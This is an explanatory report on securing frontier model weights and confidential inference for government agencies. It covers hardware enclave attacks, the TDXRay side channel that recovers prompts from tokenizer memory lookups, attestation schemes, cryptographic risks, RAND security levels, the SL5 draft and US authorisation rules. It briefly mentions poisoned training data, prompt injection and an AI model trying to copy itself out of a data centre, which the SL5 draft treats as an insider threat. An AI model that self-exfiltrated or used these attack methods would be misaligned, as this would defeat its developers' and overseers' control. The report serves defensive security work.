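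AMD has repaired several other flaws that Shen and Qin list. In RMPocalypse, a hostile hypervisor interferes with the Reverse Map Table, which is supposed to catch swapped pages, while the processor is setting it up. Fabricked misdirects memory traffic during startup, and StackWarp corrupts the execution of a running virtual machine. AMD's updates for such flaws carry higher version numbers, so a KMS can refuse any machine that lacks them.

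BadAML exploits a gap in what the hardware measures. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it configuration tables that can contain code. The measurement does not cover these tables, so a host can insert code into the virtual machine's kernel while the measurement still matches the approved one. An auditor therefore has to check what the loader's virtual machine accepts from the host, as well as its source code.

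Intel's TDX has had serious bugs as well. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Google and Intel of the features added since the first version, including live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The reviewers found one flaw that let a host completely compromise a confidential virtual machine, and four that leaked memory from the software module that manages TDX. An agency that does not need live migration has good reason to ask for it to be turned off.

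### Reading prompts without decrypting them

Whoever controls the host can also learn what a program is doing by watching which parts of memory it uses. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used this method against language models in an attack called TDXRay, which needs no physical access.

Before a model can process the analyst's report, a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a large table. The host cannot read the table in the virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it can detect which entries the tokenizer looks up. Most models' vocabularies are public, so the sequence of lookups reveals the text. In a test with a small Llama model, the researchers recovered 287 of 500 short questions without error. The model ran on the processor alone, but a confidential GPU would not have helped, because the tokenizer runs on the processor before the GPU receives anything.

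The researchers found that all three Intel server generations they tested were vulnerable. In November 2025 they notified Intel and several companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Google and Anthropic. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following the company's guidelines. Hornetz and colleagues agree that this is possible. They built a tokenizer that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the text, and found the slowdown acceptable because running the model still takes most of the time.

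Intel holds the serving software responsible for the leak, and attestation will not show whether anyone has fixed it. A ministry should ask its supplier whether the tokenizer is protected against it. It should ask the same about any other program that looks up secret text in a table, which may include the search in a document store.

### What researchers have found in GPUs

The published attacks on NVIDIA's confidential mode itself are less serious. Gu and colleagues found that a host could repeat, reorder or drop management commands by altering some of their readable metadata. The timing of some transfers also reveals their size. The researchers could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed. The lack of a known break is therefore weaker evidence of security than it would be for an open design.

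University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes another GPU attack, GPUBreach, which a customer can launch. The customer's program repeatedly accesses some cells of a GPU's memory until electrical interference changes the contents of neighbouring cells. Flaws in the GPU's drivers then let the attacker take control of the whole host computer, despite the standard hardware barrier between devices and the computer's memory. A TEE should withstand a takeover of the host, but where the attack works, someone who only rents a GPU could gain the same access as a hostile host.

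### Do physical attacks count?

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel also declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for the two earlier attacks. Its newer server processors have an optional integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but this mode does not protect against an interposer that only observes memory traffic.

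Memory encryption protects against a thief who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere, as in a cold-boot attack, but the chip makers do not claim that it protects against an attacker who tampers with the machine while it runs.

Asad and colleagues trust the cloud company to guard the hardware but not to run the hypervisor. They argue that the new attacks confirm that the chip makers drew this line in the right place. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The disagreement depends on whom the customer is worried about.

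Suppose first that the ministry trusts the contractor as a company but not every one of its administrators. The contractor locks the racks, films the room and lets nobody open a server alone. A rogue administrator with only a password can't install an interposer, and the TEE stops that person from simply reading the memory. A technician in the room would need an accomplice. The chip makers' position is reasonable in this case, because the building's security guards against the physical attacks that the processor does not. Software attacks are still possible, so the contractor has to install updates promptly.

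The suspected attacker may be the host itself, such as a contractor acting on a secret court order or a data centre in an unfriendly country. The developer might also suspect a ministry that runs the model in its own building. Such a host owns the server, controls the kernel and employs the guards. It can spend months on the attack, and a cost of $1,000 is trivial compared with the value of a leading model. A secret order could even require the host to attack the hardware.

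Asad and colleagues' division of trust works if the company is careless or has been hacked, but not if it is dishonest or under compulsion, because the same management controls both the hypervisor and the locks. A developer that wants to keep its weights from the state that owns the building needs physical protection outside the state's control, such as its own guards or an enclosure that destroys the keys when opened. Otherwise it has to rely on the state's promises and decide which models it is willing to risk.

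### Tying the machine to a known owner

An honest, well-guarded data centre does not prevent forged attestation reports, because the forger's machine is somewhere else. An ordinary report identifies the software and the chip but not the building. Intel advises anyone relying on a report to understand how well the platform is physically protected, and several groups have proposed ways to check this.

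*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) supplements the processor's attestation report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a computer started. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM. The virtual machine links the TPM's record to the attestation report, and the verifier checks that both describe the same startup on the same physical machine. This check should fail if an attacker combines a genuine TPM record from a data centre with a processor report from a machine elsewhere. The researchers built a working version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. The method does not work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which does not yet record enough about the running system.

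*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler defence. Every processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the chip maker's certificate. The organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the verifier checks that this certificate is valid after checking the attestation report as usual. A thief who has extracted the key from a server at home can still forge reports, but only for that server's processor, whose identifier the organisation has not certified. In Sakurai's prototype the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, whereas a TPM's signed record can take 300 to 550 milliseconds.

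The organisation can also withdraw a certificate immediately when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai compares the scheme with several alternatives:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | The cloud company, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and delays |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs machines | Worth only as much as that organisation's physical security |
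| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors only, and apparently closed to other organisations |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance (a separate project) | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks, such as witnesses visiting the site |

For the ministry, such a list would be short and easy to maintain. If the contractor has forty servers, the developer's KMS and the analysts' computers need to accept only the processors in those servers. The method also suits an air-gapped site, because staff can bring in the certificates on a disk and check them without a network. The GPUs need to be listed too, because TEE.fail used an attestation from a GPU in another computer. Sakurai's scheme covers only processors, but each NVIDIA GPU has a permanent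 identity that a site could list.

These schemes prove who is responsible for a machine but rely on that party being honest. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a neutral third party that would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That is plausible for a large cloud company with thousands of customers, but a government has different incentives, and an intelligence service may care little about losing customers. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, including anyone who tampered with them before delivery.

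A certificate from the ministry is worthless to a developer that fears the ministry itself. Before shipping the servers, the developer could instead inspect them, record their identifiers and sign the certificates itself. This would prove that the weights are going to a machine the developer once examined, but not that nobody has opened the machine since.

### Encrypted copies that a thief can keep

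An attacker who cannot break the hardware today can copy the encrypted weights and try to decrypt them later. The contractor is especially well placed to do this, because it stores the files and relays the message in which the KMS sends the data key to the loader. A symmetric cipher, which uses the same data key to encrypt and decrypt, protects the weights, and the loader's public key protects the data key in transit. If a recording of the key message becomes readable in ten years, the attacker can extract the data key and decrypt the weights, however strong the symmetric cipher is.

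The symmetric cipher looks safe. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack works on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 and requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks chosen by the attacker. A two-terabyte model contains about 2^37 blocks, none of them chosen by the thief. Developers can also encrypt weights with 256-bit keys, which leave a larger margin because that version of AES has fourteen rounds.

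Public-key cryptography is at greater risk. Experts have long expected large quantum computers to break the methods in common use, so NIST has standardised post-quantum replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that solves some of these problems far faster at large sizes than anyone had thought possible.

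A panel of cryptographers examined the result, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that it does not currently threaten either standard. At the sizes used in practice, the new algorithm needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and the result means that larger keys add less protection against quantum computers than designers had believed. That is a reason for anyone storing ciphertext for decades to choose the highest security level now.

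Two days after the lattice papers, US agencies gave a different warning, about cryptography already in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies say that the flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and to finish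 critical systems earlier.

Neither company has named an affected algorithm, so a ministry cannot tell which of its connections are at risk. It should assume that any of its older public-key methods might be vulnerable, and first change those protecting messages that carry data keys and requests, because a later change will not protect messages that someone has already recorded. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics. With a hybrid key exchange, a thief would have to break both schemes to recover the data key.

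Signatures are less urgent in one respect, because they only have to be secure when someone checks them. An attacker gains nothing in 2035 by forging a report that a KMS accepted in 2026. But if a signature scheme fails while it is still in use, an attacker could forge attestation reports without touching any hardware, and listing the approved processors would not help if the chip makers' certificates relied on the same scheme. AMD signs its reports with an elliptic-curve method, one of the older kinds. It is unclear from the companies' statement whether the weaknesses affect such methods.

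Some signatures will also take longer to replace than others. A developer can start signing its loaders and weights with a new scheme as soon as the verifying software supports it. For attestation, the chip maker has to supply at least new firmware and certificates, and possibly new chips. A ministry that expects to keep its servers for five years should ask, before buying them, whether their attestation can move to a post-quantum signature. It should also avoid schemes that are too new. HAWK was a candidate for a future NIST signature standard until July 2026, when Anthropic's model helped recover working signing keys for a small test version in a few hours on one server. A second team, using an OpenAI model, broke the same scheme with a different mathematical method.

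The ministry probably has more to lose from later decryption than the developer does, because the analyst's report may name an informant who is still alive when it is decrypted. A model that leads the field in 2026 may be worth little to a competitor in 2036, although it could still help someone do harm if it has dangerous abilities.

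## Security levels for model weights and the proposed SL5 standard

Whether a site is secure enough for a model depends on who might try to steal it. The usual scale for grading such attackers comes from RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessed passwords to a military takeover, and estimated which attackers could manage each one. They then defined five levels by the attackers a system should withstand:

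| Level | Attackers a system at this level should withstand | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
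| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after all the others had failed. A TEE and the locked room around it therefore count as only one layer against a spy with an interposer, because today's TEEs fail once the spy gets into the room.

RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks for security teams. The experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

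The scale covers only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for the know-how behind a model. This know-how is harder to contain than weights because an engineer can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

### What SL4 and SL5 require of confidential computing

SL4 is the first level to require confidential computing. The TEE must resist physical attack, keep the decryption key inside it, and run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. All external connections must pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. This hardware must also limit the total data leaving the protected system, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year.

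For SL5, RAND gives developers two options. They can keep the weights on a completely isolated network, where several people review any data that leaves and the total outflow stays below 50 GB a month. Or they can put the whole model inside a sealed device, similar to the tamper-resistant modules that certificate authorities use to hold their most valuable keys. The device would run and fine-tune the model but could not output the weights.

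RAND expected all production systems, including those on a customer's premises, to use such sealed devices, but it knew of none in 2024. It also judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 or protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states.

### Turning the top level into requirements

A benchmark is too general for a developer to use when ordering a building or a chip. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to write requirements that are specific enough. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the project's first draft, published in March and updated in June. The draft is a control overlay, a set of additions and changes to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. It has 43 controls in 10 families and covers only measures that take years to prepare, leaving the rest to later versions.

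Security staff from leading developers helped to shape it. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although being named there does not imply endorsement.

The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. Thiergart and colleagues intend it mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for that research than for sale to customers. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider, but have not yet added measures specific to that threat.

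### An isolated network with Weight Enclaves

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It can join several sites if the traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

Any machine in this network that handles the weights must be in a Weight Enclave, a further isolated zone. The enclave is a group of machines in one building, not a TEE as the name might suggest, and those machines still need their own hardware protection. Only tested and signed code may run there, and engineers may not run code interactively. A model doing AI research would send its experiments to confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 network, where unreviewed code can do less damage.

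Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to each other over a network. Data that exceeds an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks. This might be unworkable for a developer that trains one model across several sites, because the sites must keep exchanging large updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a daily exchange of disks as one speculative solution.

### Construction to intelligence-community rules

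The buildings follow ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for rooms that hold its most sensitive material. The draft calls these rooms Red Zones, and every machine and terminal on the SL5 network must be inside one.

A Red Zone is a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind someone else. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding and filtered power contain electronic signals that a spy outside could use to work out what the equipment is processing.

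Some rules are stricter than the intelligence community's own. Even encrypted traffic from a Weight Enclave needs a hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves the Red Zone, whereas ordinary secure rooms need this only for unencrypted traffic. Racks that process protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power), though the Task Force has not settled whether the racks need the full amount.

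A government normally inspects and approves such rooms itself. Under the draft, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager would do so instead. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question.

### Accelerators that do not trust the host

The draft makes the accelerator responsible for its own security. Data should arrive encrypted from its source, become readable only inside the accelerator, and be encrypted again before the host can touch it. Developers would write these demands into their contracts with chip makers:

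| Demand | Control in the catalogue | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key built in at manufacture, with key storage closed to the host | SC-28(3) | Lets the chip prove which chip it is |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | SC-49 | Keeps out a host with full privileges |
| Attestation | IA-3 | Lets others check the chip and its firmware without trusting the host |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | SC-8(1) | Defeats someone who taps the cables |
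| Checks on startup, firmware and every program | SI-7(9), SI-7(10), SI-7(15) | Stops unapproved code from running |
| Tamper protection during manufacture and use | SR-9, SR-9(1) | Detects physical attacks, and may erase secrets in response |

NVIDIA's Blackwell already offers attestation and encrypted NVLink. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that its memory isolation and code checks still depend on a TEE in the processor, and that commercial products come with no guarantee that they resist physical attacks.

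Current accelerators are also vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. For example, one approved program might copy a block of memory and another might prepare data for output. Each is harmless when used as intended, but a hostile host could run them in an order that sends out the weights. Signature checks would not catch this because both programs are genuine.

One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and also removes the need for users to trust the processor. Another remedy is to merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them can leak data. A developer could do that without waiting for a chip maker, but it would complicate the developer's software.

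The end-to-end encryption requirement would also change how the analyst's computer sends the report. On today's servers, a tokenizer on the processor reads the text first, and the TDXRay attack exploited this step to recover users' questions. If only the accelerator may read the text, the tokenizer has to run on the accelerator or on the analyst's computer.

### Vetting the staff

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary employees to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. At the two highest levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. The developer repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

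Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a custodian.

A company can copy the government's vetting form but lacks the government's powers of investigation. It can check only the records that private employers may lawfully use, and privacy law in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues therefore doubt that private vetting can be good enough for SL5, and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation.

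### Checking suppliers and incoming data

For hardware, the draft mostly applies existing NIST guidance. The developer keeps an inventory of suppliers, passes its security rules down to their subcontractors, and inspects critical parts, for example with X-rays. It also tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read their memory and that they reject unsigned firmware.

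Incoming data also counts as part of the supply chain because, like a component, it can carry an attack. Training data may contain examples that plant a hidden behaviour, and a prompt may contain instructions meant to take over the model. All outside data stays in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and human reviewers examine anything flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing detector is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

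### Limiting how fast data can leave

A spy who has defeated every other defence and controls a machine inside the Weight Enclave still has to get the weights out. If the hardware limits the outbound connection to a very low data rate, the theft takes a long time, whatever software the spy has compromised.

The draft requires such a limit but leaves the number to each developer. Some illustrative figures show why it could work. A model whose weights fill one terabyte contains 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take

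8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

Answers are far smaller. If the enclave produces 10,000 tokens a second and each takes 4 bytes, it needs

10,000 tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 320,000 bits per second, or 0.32 megabits.

A 1-megabit link would therefore carry all the answers, but a thief could use the spare capacity, so a tighter limit is better. A thief might also not need the full terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform fairly well with each weight cut to 4 bits, and that part of a model may be dangerous on its own. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that compression shortens a theft and makes it more likely to succeed before anyone notices.

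| Outbound limit (illustrative) | Time to steal the full terabyte | Time to steal a tenth | Tokens per second at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 31,250 |
| 0.32 megabits per second | 289 days | 29 days | 10,000 |
| RAND's SL4 example, 5% of the weights per year | 20 years | 2 years | About 400 |

RAND's safety margin cuts the 93 days to nine, which is too short to rely on. The 5% limit gives far better protection but would severely disrupt a popular public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, with some considering them extremely useful and inexpensive and others considering them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate users.

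If the staff of a single ministry hold 10,000 conversations in an eight-hour day and each answer has 500 tokens, the model sends out about 174 tokens a second, which fits even under the 5% limit. The ministry would reach the limit much sooner if it used the model to produce images or large amounts of software.

Developers can also reduce the amount of data that leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending only a plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) goes further by proposing that the strongest models would only answer questions from a weaker model, using a strictly limited number of bits, and the weaker model would write the full text. Compression helps the defender because text generally compresses better than weights.

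The limit applies to each enclave separately. A thief who broke into ten sites holding the same model could take a different tenth from each, so a developer that supplies many agencies should account for the number of copies when setting the limit. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the enclave needs guards and inspections too.

### When an outside agency sends the requests

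The draft covers development, training and internal use. The network it specifies allows no public services or outside connections, so the analyst at the defence ministry could not reach a model on it.

The ministry could join the network as a remote office, which Thiergart and colleagues allow if every room with a terminal is a Red Zone. A defence ministry may already have rooms built to similar rules, but its analysts would need SenL-5 vetting or a constant escort unless the developer agreed to accept their government clearances. Alternatively, the developer could put a Weight Enclave at the ministry's site and connect it only to the ministry's own isolated network. A gateway for requests from ordinary government networks would be more convenient, but it would break the air gap. For production systems of this kind, RAND proposes the sealed device, which nobody had built when RAND wrote.

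The rules for incoming data also need changing, because they apply to prompts. The analyst's classified report would go through screening, and a person might read it if the screening raised an alarm. Security staff would also keep samples of detected attacks for study. An agency that investigates cyberattacks would trigger these alarms constantly, because its requests would contain real malicious code. To keep such requests secret from the developer, the screening would have to run inside a TEE, and the agency's own cleared staff would have to review the alarms and hold the samples.

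A harder problem is that the draft standard treats the site operator as trusted. At a ministry, the operator would be the party the developer may fear, and it would also control the device that limits outbound data. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and it warns that weights are much harder to protect when a country's intelligence services use state power against organisations on its own soil.

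The accelerator requirements suit this situation best because they are meant to hold even when the host is hostile and someone attacks the hardware. A developer considering a government site should therefore prioritise them over the building rules. It could also ask for the outbound limit to be enforced inside a sealed enclosure that its own staff inspect. The government is unlikely to let a company's security officer approve a building that holds state secrets, and will want to issue its own authorisation.

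### The argument for starting now

Secure sites take years to plan and build. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design, so a developer that asks for a tamper-resistant accelerator only when it needs one will have to wait for another generation of chips. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. On the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches that level, according to the Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

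In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national programme in the United States. Nevo argues that competition alone will not produce enough security, because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and falls behind its rivals if it alone pays for protection. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, also argue that Washington should treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility.

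The proposed programme would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. These pilots would handle sensitive work for government clients, a use that the SL5 draft leaves out. They could also house a model found after training to be too dangerous to keep anywhere else. Full-scale data centres would follow. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them much as they run the US national laboratories.

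### Cost, lost productivity and dependence on the state

Nevo expects the full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also reports that stronger security could cost the leading developers heavily. Supporters reply that the aim is only to have SL5 available, and that nobody has to switch it on until the danger justifies it. Waiting postpones the disruption to daily work, but much of the money has to be spent beforehand on buildings and chips that might never be needed at that level.

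These measures would considerably disrupt daily work. Engineers who now change a program and rerun it within minutes would have to wait for it to be tested and signed before it could use the weights. Much existing software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, which RAND would already restrict at SL3. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some wanted only a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered so small a number unnecessary or unworkable.

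Companies cannot buy some of the measures. The US government has not shared some of its anti-tamper technology, and only a state can offer full security vetting or counterintelligence. Nevo also wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every quarter with methods that commercial testers cannot copy. A developer that accepts this help gives the state detailed knowledge of its defences. That may be worthwhile if the developer is worried about foreign spies, but it is a bad idea if the same government will host the weights and the developer does not trust it.

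### How close developers are

The leading developers are far from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said neither had fully reached that level.

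Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outsiders can miss defences that a company keeps secret, so the exact level is uncertain. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's own risk report in August described its security for its more capable models as not good enough. The company said its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown flaws. It added that no leading developer meets that standard and that it is investing heavily to do so.

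A government planning an SL5 site should consider how secure other copies of the weights are. RAND lists less secure copies among the ways around a strong defence, and the developer will normally keep its own. If those stay at about SL3, a foreign intelligence service can steal the same model from the developer instead. The SL5 site would still protect the ministry's classified reports, which the developer's network never holds.

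## Government authorisation rules and the NIST draft for AI data centres

No law requires agencies to follow the SL5 draft. An analyst may put a classified report into a model only if the government has authorised the system, meaning it has formally decided that the system may handle data of that sensitivity. If the analyst worked for the US Defense Department, the contractor's system would first have to satisfy several sets of rules. These rules are meant to protect the government's data, and any protection they give the developer's weights is mostly a side effect.

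### What the control catalogue asks for

Most of the US rules draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand security controls. An agency first judges how much harm would follow if someone disclosed, altered or blocked access to a system's information. It then takes the matching baseline (low, moderate or high), a ready-made selection of controls from the catalogue, and adjusts it. Assessors test the controls, and a senior official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf by signing an authorisation to operate.

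The catalogue already contains controls that suit confidential computing. SC-49 requires hardware-enforced separation, and SC-28(3) requires protected storage for cryptographic keys. The SL5 draft applies both to accelerators, but NIST's high baseline includes neither, so a system can meet every control in that baseline with GPUs that have no confidential mode.

The harm test also disadvantages the developer, because it concerns the agency's information and operations, and the weights usually belong to someone else. A chatbot that answers questions about published tax guidance might be rated low impact even if it runs one of the most valuable models in the world. The official who signs the authorisation may consider the weights, but works for the agency. A developer that wants more protection has to get it through the contract, or by refusing to release the data key to machines that don't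 meet its requirements.

### FedRAMP High, now Class D

FedRAMP is the US programme that assesses commercial cloud services for federal agencies, so that each agency does not have to repeat the whole assessment. In May 2026 it replaced its impact levels with classes, and "High" became Class D. It also began calling its decisions certifications instead of authorisations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that this change was meant to avoid confusion with an agency's own authorisation to operate. The analyst's agency still has to sign its own authorisation, even for a certified service.

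Class D is for unclassified data whose loss could be catastrophic, for example in law enforcement or emergency services. The consultancy Elevate Consult estimates that Class D requires 410 to 421 controls, about 90 more than Class C, which replaced the "Moderate" level.

A company that wants to sell a model at this level must choose between a route that is closing and one that is not yet ready for Class D. The older route, Rev5, closes to new applications on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), and FedRAMP promises to keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028. Its replacement, 20x, relies more on evidence that software generates automatically. FedRAMP (2026) published requirements for a Class D pilot only on 15 October and announced the first full 20x certification at Class C on 2 November. FedScoop reports that the Class D pilot should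 start by the end of March 2027.

Attestation might suit 20x well, since a server can produce a fresh, signed report whenever an assessor wants one. FedRAMP would first have to decide what such a report proves. The agency also needs to check the encryption. Federal systems normally have to use cryptographic modules that have passed a government testing programme. A confidential GPU does some of its encryption in its own hardware, so a buyer should ask whether the GPU's module has passed, as well as the one in the server's software. FedRAMP proposed changes to its rules on cryptographic modules in October 2026.

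In August 2025, GSA, which runs FedRAMP, announced a faster route to authorisation for AI chat services that federal staff would use routinely (GSA, 2025). The services had to be in demand, available through GSA's purchasing scheme and able to meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months. FedRAMP added ChatGPT to the priority list in September 2025. The criteria help agencies get popular products quickly, but they have little to do with who can read a model's weights.

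### The Defense Department's levels

The Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's and grades cloud services by the data they may hold. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out the levels in DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*:

| Level | Data it covers | Amazon regions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Information approved for public release, and some of low sensitivity | US East and West |
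| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as material for official use only | GovCloud |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | GovCloud |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Secret Region |

The right-hand column comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. DISA grants these provisional approvals to particular services rather than to a whole company, so a new AI service in an approved region needs its own assessment before the analyst can use it.

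A report marked Secret requires a Level 6 cloud. According to STIG Viewer (2024), a site that republishes the department's security settings, that cloud must run on dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified processing. This keeps other customers off the machines and restricts entry to the building, but the contractor's cleared administrators can still access the servers.

Nothing above Secret falls under this scheme. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025) leaves those missions to existing department policies.

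### National security systems

US law treats national security systems separately. These are systems that handle classified information or support intelligence work, military command or weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems writes the rules for them, and its instruction CNSSI 1253 sets out how agencies should choose controls from SP 800-53. The Defense Department's cloud rules incorporate the committee's requirements. InfusionPoints' *DISA Releases Rev 5 Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* notes that a later edition of those rules added the committee's cloud policy, CNSSP-32.

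Two offices of the same department might therefore run the same model under different rules, one to summarise supplier contracts at Level 4 and the other to plan operations at Level 6, even though the weights are equally worth stealing in both. Because both sets of rules start from the same catalogue, the stricter set probably has many of the same gaps on accelerators, although classified supplements may fill some of them.

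### Where the standards miss accelerators and weights

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, with the way AI data centres work. The think tank concluded that the standards work well in the environments they were designed for, but that they were not designed for training frontier models. Developers and operators have to treat a training site as an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls.

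The study covers sites where one company owns everything and trains its own models. Inference for an agency involves more parties and less traffic between machines, so the study's findings need some adapting.

One gap is that conventional rules are designed for attackers who cross a boundary, where a firewall can inspect the traffic. In an AI cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators over links that have no inspection point. The analyst's model, for example, may run on eight GPUs in one server that exchange data entirely over NVLink. Confidential mode makes inspection harder still, because Blackwell encrypts those links. An assessor would therefore have to accept attestation of what is running at each end of a link, instead of evidence from traffic inspection.

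In both kinds of site, an intruder who takes over the management network, which connects the servers' baseboard management controllers, can spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating this network as the most privileged in the building.

Existing standards also don't list the assets that attackers would want to steal. The study's main example is the checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that lets training resume after a failure. Anyone who copies a checkpoint has the model. An inference site doesn't need training checkpoints, but it still holds the weights. The standards also lack agreed terms for events such as the theft of weights, so if an intruder copied the developer's model but none of the agency's files, the agency might not recognise a breach that it has to report.

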